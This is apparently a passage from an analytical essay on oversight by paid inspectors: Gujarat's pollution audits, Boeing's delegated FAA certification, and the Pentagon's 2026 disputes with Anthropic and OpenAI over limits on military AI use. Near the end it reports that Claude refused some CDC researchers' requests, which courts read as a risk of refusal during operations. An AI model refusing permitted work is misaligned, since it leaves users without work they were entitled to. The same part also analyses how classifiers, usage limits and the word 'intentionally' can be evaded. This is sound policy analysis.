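The department's rules already require some federal oversight of nuclear facilities, however good the operator's system is. Hanford's federal office made this easier in 2022 by giving all the site's contractors common definitions of fault severity, so that it could compare them. But someone in government still has to know enough about the work to recognise a wrong grade. An agency that relies on self-checking because it is short of experts will have trouble telling whether the self-checking works.

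## Inspectors paid by the firms they inspect: Gujarat's factories and Boeing's aircraft

In many industries a company chooses and pays the outside auditor who inspects it. Unlike an operator that assesses itself, the auditor has no direct stake in the factory or aircraft, but she wants the company to hire her again, and it may not if she reports a serious fault.

### When an honest report pays

Let g be the auditor's gain from a false report, q the probability that someone rechecks it, and F the penalty if the recheck exposes it. An auditor who cares only about money reports truthfully if

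qF ≥ g.

The gain g includes any bribe, the money she saves by skipping tests, and future fees from a pleased client. Suppose honesty would cost her 25 in future fees and the regulator rechecks one report in ten. F must then be at least 250. If other companies also avoid her because they hear she is strict, g might be 100, and F must be at least 1,000.

A small audit firm may be unable to pay that much, and the same limit weakens penalties for the operator of a weapons plant. If the most the audit firm can lose is 100, the regulator must recheck a quarter of its reports to deter misreporting that would gain it 25.

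Rechecks can also be wrong. Smoke from a boiler varies from day to day, so a second reading may differ from an honest first one. Suppose a recheck exposes 80 per cent of false reports but also wrongly marks 20 per cent of honest ones as false. Lying then raises the chance of a penalty after a recheck by only 60 percentage points. With q at 10 per cent, the penalty F must rise to about 417 to deter a gain of 25, and an honest auditor would lose about 8 per report on average to wrongful penalties.

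The regulator can instead reduce g. If a company cannot choose or dismiss its auditor, a favourable report earns her no future business. With g down to 5 and accurate rechecks of one report in ten, a penalty of 50 is enough. But g rarely falls to zero, because she might still take a bribe or save work by skipping the tests.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, has required outside pollution audits since 1996. Each of the smaller plants covered by the scheme hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

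The scheme's written rules were strict. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports and could close a plant that broke its pollution limits.

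In practice, the board considered the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality, so q was close to zero. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $210 to $320 at the time). Plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably did not take all the required samples. Several auditors with good reputations had cut back or left the business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

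### The experiment of 2009 and 2010

The researchers worked with the board on a trial covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. For the 233 plants, they made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors, at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
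- Technical staff from other institutions, mostly engineering colleges, rechecked a random 20 per cent of visits, typically about six days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate third of auditors received 35,000 rupees per plant, the middle third 40,000 and the most accurate third 52,500.

The researchers also arranged rechecks at plants under the old system, so they could compare reports with independent measurements in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported far more airborne dust readings just below the legal limit than the rechecks found. A false reading in that range lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean.

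| Dust readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | In auditors' reports | In rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audits under the old system wrongly reported that a plant complied. The new system cut these false reports by 80 per cent, according to 3ie, which funded the study. That implies a rate of about 6 per cent. IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?* describes reports under the new system as statistically equal to the truth. This seems too generous for dust, because auditors still reported 39 per cent of readings just below the limit, while rechecks found 14 per cent there.

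Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. If readings followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

Adding government inspections had a weaker effect. In a separate part of the trial, officials increased their visits to half of the plants from about two a year to four. They found more violations and threatened more closures, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. "The Value of Regulatory Discretion" (2018), by the same researchers, attributes this to which plants got the extra visits. The board already aimed its ordinary inspections at the plants it suspected most, so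 the randomly assigned extra visits mostly went to plants it had little reason to punish.

### Which changes mattered

Every plant under the trial's new system had randomly assigned auditors, central payment, rechecks and a fee nearly twice the average market price, so the data cannot show how much each change contributed. Accuracy pay started a year later, but it applied to all the auditors in the new system. By then they also had a year's experience of rechecks, so comparing the two years cannot isolate the effect of accuracy pay. Separating the effects of the changes would have required more groups, such as one with random assignment but no rechecks.

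Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period, and they reported more accurately when the researchers had assigned them than when the plant had hired them. Changing the incentives therefore made auditors report more accurately, apart from any effect of selecting more honest ones.

The inequality suggests that each change depended on the other. Random assignment removes future fees from g, but an auditor on a flat fee who expects no recheck can still save most of the 40,000 rupees that a proper audit costs by inventing the figures at her desk. Rechecks alone would have required a large penalty. An auditor who hoped for two more years of work from a plant, at 24,000 rupees a year, had up to 48,000 rupees to lose by being honest. With a 20 per cent chance of a recheck, the penalty would have to be 240,000 rupees, ten times the average fee, to offset that loss.

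The old system in Gujarat was so poor that almost any independent auditor would have improved on it. The gains would probably be smaller where regulators already read the reports or auditors have a valuable reputation to protect.

### Whether the reform lasted

The board approved a permanent version in 2012 and put it into force in January 2015 (3ie 2019). It provided for random assignment of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic experts. Accounts differ on who pays. A grant report reproduced by Grantome mentions that all audits are paid for centrally, while 3ie mentions only the set fee. A fixed fee stops the plant from shopping for a cheap audit, but an auditor who has to collect her fee from the plant may still want to please it.

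Random assignment lasted at least several years. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment* (2020) records that the board was still assigning auditors at random that year.

The board made less progress in using the reports. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined reports on 26 industrial sites, including power stations and refineries, for 2017–18 and 2018–19. According to CAG's *Other important issues* (2022), only six of the reports calculated the total quantity of air pollution, and five of those six got it wrong. The board had not asked the auditors who wrote the reports about the missing figures. Some readings did not match the board's own inspections, though pollution can vary from day to day. The public could not see the reports. The state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018, although the number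 of permits the board had issued more than tripled between 2008 and 2020.

These sites were mostly unlike the small textile plants in the trial, so CAG's findings do not show that auditors of those plants went back to inventing figures. The findings suggest, however, that plants had less to fear from an accurate report, and that this fear had led the worst polluters to clean up.

In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors and bar them from auditing their own earlier work. Another provision lets auditors carry out audits assigned by a project's owner, which is not entirely consistent with random assignment. The rules also leave fees to later guidelines, so they do not settle who will pay the auditors.

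### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on inspectors who depend even more on the company they inspect, because that company employs them. Federal law (49 U.S.C. § 44702(d)) lets the FAA delegate examination, testing, inspection and the issuing of the resulting certificate to a qualified private person. The FAA can withdraw the delegation at any time for any reason it considers appropriate.

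Aircraft need several kinds of approval. A type certificate confirms that a design meets the safety rules. A production certificate confirms that the manufacturer can build aircraft to that design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly.

For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers at manufacturers to act for it, and they dealt directly with its staff. Under rules it adopted in 2005, it can instead authorise a whole organisation, through an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing received one in 2009 and could then choose the members of its ODA unit itself, under FAA-approved procedures. Boeing's ordinary engineering teams send their test results and analyses to the unit, which decides whether they show compliance. The FAA decides which approvals to delegate, and supervises and audits the unit. FAA (2026)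 calls the unit "an independent group within the company," but Boeing pays its members' salaries and employs their colleagues.

### What the 737 MAX inquiries found

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply, and the pilots could not regain control.

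The US House transportation committee published the most detailed account of the certification in September 2020. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of the delegates who responded perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show how many gave in to it, but an employee who fears for her career has a large g even if nobody offers her a bribe.

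The committee also found that delegates had kept important information from the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four delegates knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that anyone at Boeing told the FAA. A delegate also agreed with a 2013 decision by Boeing staff not to describe MCAS to outsiders as a new function. The staff made that decision because calling MCAS new might lead to more certification work and pilot training.

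Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount on each aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator.

Delegation explains only part of what went wrong, because even without delegates a regulator has to rely on the manufacturer for much of its information. Boeing later gave MCAS much more power to move the tail. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change but key certification engineers did not. In a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS while the agency was deciding how much training pilots needed. The FAA had not delegated that decision. A jury later acquitted one of the two technical pilots of fraud.

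### The reform law of 2020

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Since 2022, the FAA must approve each new member a manufacturer selects for its unit. The Act protects members' right to speak directly to FAA staff and requires the agency to assign them advisers. If a manager interferes with a member's work, the company can face a civil penalty.

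Other provisions deal with the failures of the MAX. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. The agency may not delegate approval of critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react to those features.

The Act left the company in control of unit members' salaries. An expert panel created under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that made retaliation harder, but that it could still retaliate through decisions about pay and the order of layoffs. The FAA can now veto the people Boeing chooses, but Boeing could still give a smaller raise to a member who withholds or delays approvals.

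### The return of final inspections

In its best-known sanction, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. FAA inspectors then cleared each finished aircraft themselves. The sanction left most delegated design work in place, even though the approval that had gone wrong with MCAS was a design approval.

In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because four bolts were missing. FAA employees had been issuing every final certificate for the MAX, so one of them must have cleared that aircraft. Workers at the factory had removed the panel to reach damaged rivets without recording it, and the cabin wall later hid where the bolts should have been. An inspector whom Boeing doesn't pay can still miss a fault if it is already hidden when she inspects the aircraft.

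The FAA had already tried in 2023 to let Boeing issue the certificates again. According to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that officials had used no objective criteria and had based the 787 decision on three inspections.

The second attempt was more systematic. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months the agency judged their findings comparable, and it let Boeing resume issuing all the certificates from 20 July 2026. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the agency had also raised its limit on MAX production from 38 to 47 aircraft a month.

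Alternating weeks between Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's was a sensible test, because if Boeing's inspectors had routinely ignored faults, they would have recorded fewer than the FAA's. But the two groups examined different aircraft, so the comparison could fail to reveal an occasional serious omission. Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing the results and that Boeing would get its authority back if they matched. Boeing has less reason to be careful now, unless the FAA keeps rechecking finished aircraft at random. The agency plans to continue audits and inspections, with more attention to earlier stages of production, where an inspector would have had a better chance of noticing the missing bolts.

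In 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for three years instead of the standard five, to make sure that Boeing carried out required improvements, according to Reuters' *FAA must address concerns before extending Boeing regulatory program, senator says*. It renewed the authorisation for another three years from June 2025, after seeing improvements in most areas, according to AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing’s Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements*. A shorter term gives the agency more frequent chances to withdraw the authority, but that would be hard to do if the FAA lacked the staff to take over the work.

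### The case for delegation

The FAA delegates mainly because it cannot match the manufacturers' expertise. According to View from the Wing, the FAA has about 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers. In 2019 the agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. Even with the money, it would have to recruit many of those employees from the companies they would inspect.

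Like workers at the weapons plants, delegates can notice faults that a visiting official would miss, and can raise a design problem while it is still cheap to fix.

The safety record is also strong. In 2004, GAO found that delegates carried out more than 90 per cent of the FAA's certification work. US passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash, mostly flying aircraft certified under this system. Pilot training, air traffic control and airline maintenance also contributed, so the record cannot show how much delegation helped. It does show that aircraft can be safe when their inspectors are on a company's payroll.

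### Selection, payment, rechecks and losses

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, trial | Boeing's unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the inspector | The plant | Researchers, at random | Boeing, with FAA approval |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | Boeing |
| Who rechecks | The board, rarely | Outside technical staff, 20% of visits | The FAA |
| Who bears the loss from a missed fault | Mainly people nearby | Mainly people nearby | Passengers and crew, but also Boeing |

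The last row may explain why Boeing's arrangement has worked better than Gujarat's old one. A textile plant saves money by polluting and bears little of the harm, so it has a reason to want a false report. Boeing lost more than $20 billion over the MAX crashes and the grounding that followed, and a manufacturer that expects such losses should want its inspectors to find faults.

That motive has limits. Suppose fixing a possible fault would delay an aircraft and cost $50 million, and leaving it alone creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $20 billion. The expected loss is $20 million, so a company that ignored the deaths would leave the fault alone. Its managers have even less reason to fix it, because they answer for the delay this year and may have left their jobs before a crash.

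The four changes in Gujarat would not all suit Boeing. Random assignment works for dust measurements because any qualified auditor can take them. But a delegate who judges flight-control software needs years of experience with it, which few people outside Boeing have. The FAA could more easily send its own staff to inspect a random share of finished aircraft, because those inspections are more standardised.

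Payment would be easier to change. The FAA could charge Boeing a fee and use it to pay the delegates at rates the agency sets, which would remove the means of retaliation that the expert panel identified. Delegates might still hope for a promotion elsewhere in the company, so g would not fall to zero.

Rechecking design work requires another expert, but the agency could choose a few approvals at random after delegates had signed them and examine only those in depth. A contract can specify all of these arrangements, since a court can establish who appointed an inspector, who paid her and how many of her reports someone rechecked, whereas her independence would be much harder to prove.

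## Military use of AI: the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

In the earlier cases, a government tried to control how a private operator did its work, but in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the supplier tried to control how the government used its product. Anthropic therefore faced the problems that governments usually face. It could not watch how the military used Claude, it might be unable to prove a breach, and any remedy would probably come after the harm.

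### From the 2025 agreements to the ultimatum

In mid-2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic's had a two-year term starting in July. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) identifies it as an other transaction agreement, which meant the parties had to negotiate most of its protections themselves. Anthropic's model, Claude, also reached classified networks through software that Palantir supplies to the military.

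The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. By January 2026 the Pentagon could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Anthropic still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control.

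In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider deployment. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum, he required "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

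Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work. Hegseth warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

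Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. His lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed that restriction on companies.

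OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The agreement covered classified networks, where the company had not previously deployed its models directly. After criticism from users and from employees of AI companies, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on domestic surveillance on 2 March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reported.

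### Two statutes and two rulings

On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California threw out Anthropic's designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a statute concerning the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that an open disagreement over contract terms was not sabotage, that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, and that it had denied the company a hearing before designating it. Her evidence included an email that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying "I think we are very close here." She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier and objected only to its punishing Anthropic.

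The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulating it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought FASCSA also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department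 Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The courts also disagreed about the significance of an episode in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Lin gave the refusals little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The appeals court thought they made it reasonable to fear that Claude might also refuse during a military operation, when lives could depend on it. Each inference has some basis. A fault that the supplier repairs in days may only inconvenience a researcher but could be disastrous for a pilot. However, the agency's experience is weak evidence of how a separate model with different restrictions would behave.

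Judge Lin's injunction and the FASCSA exclusion are both in force. The Pentagon can therefore bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but the exclusion does not cover the rest of the government. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the department had set a 30 September deadline for ending all activities involving Anthropic. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for anything Anthropic refused to permit. His remarks, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), did not rule out other uses.

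Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but not how often it denies requests for rehearing.

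### A prohibition and a reference to existing law

Anthropic wanted the contract to state what the military could not do. OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and relied largely on existing law to define the limits. Its agreement is not public, but OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes several clauses.

One of them bars the military from letting the system direct autonomous weapons on its own wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause has no effect where none of these requires human control. The main Pentagon policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons.

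The department can also rewrite its own directives. OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text gives a date only for Directive 3000.09, in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. Unpublished parts of the contract may tie the other laws and policies to a date, but outsiders cannot check.

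An explicit prohibition also leaves questions open, such as how many Americans must be watched before surveillance counts as "mass" surveillance, or whether a weapon is fully autonomous if an officer approves a list of 200 targets in a minute. But it gives the supplier specific contract wording to rely on, which a court would interpret without first deciding what the law already allows. Under OpenAI's clauses, a contract dispute becomes a dispute about surveillance law or Pentagon policy. The government's lawyers have more experience with both and more access to secret information, and they usually interpret the rules first.

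Anthropic was less able to detect violations than the strict wording of its usage policy suggests. Judge Lin found that the policy was "a purely contractual limit". The company could not see the prompts that military users typed and had no technical means of enforcing the policy on them. As with Gujarat's auditors, even a large penalty does little to deter violations when the chance of discovery is close to zero. Anthropic had to rely on the department's own lawyers and inspectors, or on a leak, to learn of any violation.

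Any remedy would also come late. Under a standard procurement contract, Tillipman explains, a supplier that disputes the government's actions must usually keep performing and claim money afterwards. An other transaction agreement may not provide even that unless the parties wrote a disputes procedure into it. The supplier may have a right to terminate, but terminating would withdraw the model from every user, including the many who follow the rules, and could not undo surveillance that has already happened. If the military gets the model through an integrator such as Palantir, the developer may also have to enforce its limits through that company's contract, under which its rights would be different.

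| | Anthropic's prohibitions | OpenAI's disclosed clauses | OpenAI's technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| What defines the limit | The wording of the usage policy | Existing law and Pentagon policy | Rules that OpenAI builds into its system |
| Who interprets it first | The Pentagon, against wording Anthropic wrote | The Pentagon | OpenAI |
| Who can detect a breach | The Pentagon | The Pentagon, and OpenAI as far as its monitoring reaches | OpenAI |
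| What remedy comes, and when | Termination or a claim, after the use | Termination or a claim, after the use | A blocked request, before the use |

### The word "intentionally"

The language OpenAI added in March bars the military from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Another sentence records the department's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources.

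In a hypothetical case, a military analyst is looking for the network of a foreign arms dealer. The department has bought location records for two million mobile phones from a data broker, and the analyst asks the system to list every phone that was repeatedly near the dealer's. It returns 300 phones, of which 25 belong to Americans living in the United States.

Whether the analyst broke the clause depends on what "intentionally" means, which the published clauses do not make clear. If it refers to purpose, she has not broken the clause, because she was seeking foreign intelligence, even though the system searched the movements of thousands of Americans and picked out 25. If a use is intentional whenever the user knows what it will produce, she may have broken it, because anyone familiar with the data would expect some Americans in the results.

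If she then asks where one of the Americans sleeps, that is deliberate tracking on almost any reading. But she could instead ask for a daily update on all 300 phones, which would put the 25 Americans under continuous observation while still letting the department describe the task as monitoring a foreign network. Tillipman argues more generally that such a qualifier can make compliance depend on how officials describe a task, whatever its practical effect.

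The wording also affects what can be proved. A court could use the system's logs to verify the query, the data searched and the 300 results. The logs would not record the analyst's intention, and her supervisors would probably describe it in the most favourable terms.

Tillipman suggests that the contract could either define domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results or require particular steps whenever such results appear. In the example, the system could automatically hide the 25 Americans' details and reveal them only after a named official gave written approval. American intelligence agencies already follow similar procedures for some intercepted communications. An auditor could then count the approvals without having to judge anyone's state of mind.

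According to OpenAI, the department also "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This limit is much easier to check, because OpenAI should know which organisations have accounts. However, it does not appear in either of the clauses that OpenAI published with the announcement. The Intercept (2026) described the company's public account of the deal that week as muddled.

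The word "intentionally" still has a reasonable purpose. A flat ban on any output about an American could make the system useless for foreign intelligence, since foreigners call Americans, pay them and travel with them. An analyst would break such a ban by accident several times a day. But "intentionally" excuses foreseeable results as well as accidental ones.

### Controls in the supplier's hands

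OpenAI expects to rely less on the clauses than on its "safety stack", a set of technical safeguards. It runs the models in the cloud rather than on military devices. It also trains them to refuse some requests, and uses classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for signs of prohibited use, which it can update. OpenAI engineers and researchers with security clearances work with the military users.

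These controls can stop a prohibited use before it occurs, which a contract clause cannot do. OpenAI would not need to prove anything to a judge or wait for a disputes process first. If its software blocks a request, the government has to negotiate or go to court. In the terms of incomplete-contract theory, the company that runs the servers has residual control over each request.

Anthropic had much less of this control. The version of Claude on military systems recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the safeguard could not intervene. Anthropic also could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Michael at first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the government later dropped that argument. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court instead relied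 on Anthropic's influence over training and future versions.

However, classifiers make mistakes that the military has reason to worry about. Suppose users send a million requests a day, 20 of them prohibited. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of prohibited requests and wrongly blocks one lawful request in a thousand would stop 19 of the 20, but it would also block about 1,000 lawful ones. A company that fears a scandal may accept this trade-off, while a commander sees a tool that fails about 1,000 times a day, possibly during an attack.

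A classifier can also check only the data that passes through it. It could flag a request to follow a named person in Ohio, but could not determine whether a court had authorised the search. It might fail to detect that a file labelled with code numbers contains Americans' phone records. OpenAI says its architecture lets it "independently verify" that the military respects its limits, which seems too strong for any rule that depends on legal authority or on facts outside the system. The claim is more plausible for autonomous weapons, because a weapon that has to keep working without a data connection cannot depend on a model in the cloud. But a cloud model could still help choose a weapon's targets in advance.

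The published clauses do not cover cases where the safety stack blocks something that "all lawful purposes" allows, which Tillipman regards as the unresolved tension in these agreements. Hegseth's memorandum suggests that the Pentagon would want the lawful use to prevail. Altman has described the arrangement as dependent on goodwill. He told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to put up with them "even if our safety stack annoys them", and he expected at least one competitor to offer the military whatever it wanted.

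The appeals court's ruling has made technical controls riskier for suppliers. If training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation under FASCSA, other safeguards built into a product might be too. The Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's safety stack, so it would have some difficulty presenting the stack as a hidden danger. But it also worked with Anthropic's restrictions for almost two years before objecting to them. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could now use the law against other domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

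### Dependence and hold-up

A buyer that could choose among suppliers at the start can end up with very little choice once it has trained its staff and adapted its systems to one of them, because rivals can no longer compete on equal terms. Oliver Williamson called this the "fundamental transformation" in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Either party may then use the other's dependence to demand better terms, which economists call hold-up.

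In "Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process" (1978), Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian described a printer who installs a press for a publisher. The publisher has agreed to pay $5,500 a day, just enough to cover the printer's costs, and the next best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can threaten to leave and push the price down almost to $3,500. A printer who foresees this may refuse to install the press. Klein and his colleagues argued that such risks lead companies to sign long contracts or buy the asset.

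In the Pentagon's case, the buyer had adapted to the product. Let A be the yearly benefit of the current model after paying for it, B the same for the best replacement, and S the cost of switching, including lost service. The most that the supplier's demands can cost the buyer before it prefers to leave is

A − B + S.

If A is $40 million, B is $35 million and nobody has built anything around either model, the limit is $5 million. If switching would cost $60 million, the limit rises to $65 million, even though the model is no better. The demand could also be for a restriction on use. One that costs the military $50 million in lost capability is within the $65 million limit.

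The Washington Post, as cited by Tillipman, reported that military commanders had come to depend on Claude during the campaign in Iran, where it was generating proposed targets. It also reported that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration intended to use "government powers" to keep the technology until a replacement was ready. The phase-out of about six months also suggests that S was large. But these reports emerged during a dispute in which both sides could gain by making Claude sound indispensable, so they are weak evidence of how long a replacement would have taken.

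The military's dependence on Claude does not show that Anthropic exploited that dependence. Anthropic's two prohibitions had been in the military's terms from the beginning, and it was the Pentagon that asked to change them. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which would have lowered S and weakened his bargaining position.

Michael disagreed. He said that at a negotiating meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company for permission if it needed an exception to a prohibition. During an operation, this requirement would have given Anthropic the kind of power that hold-up theory describes. Michael also pointed out that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Judge Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic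 had no objection to it.

The government also had leverage, much of it outside the contract. Anthropic had spent 18 months obtaining a security clearance and had built models specifically for national security users, investments worth little without government customers. The Pentagon could threaten to take its business elsewhere, as any buyer can, but it could also threaten Anthropic's business with other customers. Anthropic estimated that the designations and the ban on dealing with its partners could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the $200 million ceiling on its agreement.

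The least drastic protection against hold-up is a second supplier that has already passed its security tests on the same networks. In the example, if having one reduces the cost of switching from $60 million to $10 million, the most the supplier can demand falls from $65 million to $15 million. The agreements with four developers in 2025 were a step towards this, but a contract with a rival does not help much until the rival's model works inside the software that commanders use.

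Owning the asset, the remedy that Klein and his colleagues emphasised, works less well for AI models. If Anthropic withdrew, the military could keep using its copy of Claude because the company could not switch it off. But developers release better models every few months, so the old copy would soon fall behind an adversary's model, and the department would still depend on a developer for the next version.

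### Whether procurement can replace public law

Tillipman calls the present approach "regulation by contract" and argues that it is structurally inadequate for surveillance, lethal targeting and intelligence oversight. A contract binds only its signatories, so if OpenAI obtains a strict limit on surveillance, the Pentagon can buy from a company that asked for none. Outsiders also have no part in the decision. Congress debates a surveillance statute in public and has to vote again to change it, whereas OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote their terms over a weekend and Altman announced the result on social media.

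Her argument has become stronger as the government simplifies its purchasing rules. Standard clauses give a contractor and the public some protection even when the negotiators forget to ask for it. When an agency drops those clauses and relies on individual deals, that protection depends more on the negotiators' skill and bargaining power.

The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of Anthropic. If a company may decide which lawful operations its software supports, a private board gains a say in how the country fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that took the Pentagon's side in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over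 lawful military uses (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer, 2026). Michael adds that much of the military's supply chain consists of weapons makers, and a tool they may not use to develop weapons is of limited value to them.

Amodei agrees that the military, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He told Michael that Anthropic's limits reflected its knowledge of how its models behave and where they fail, and that he was not questioning the department's expertise in running operations.

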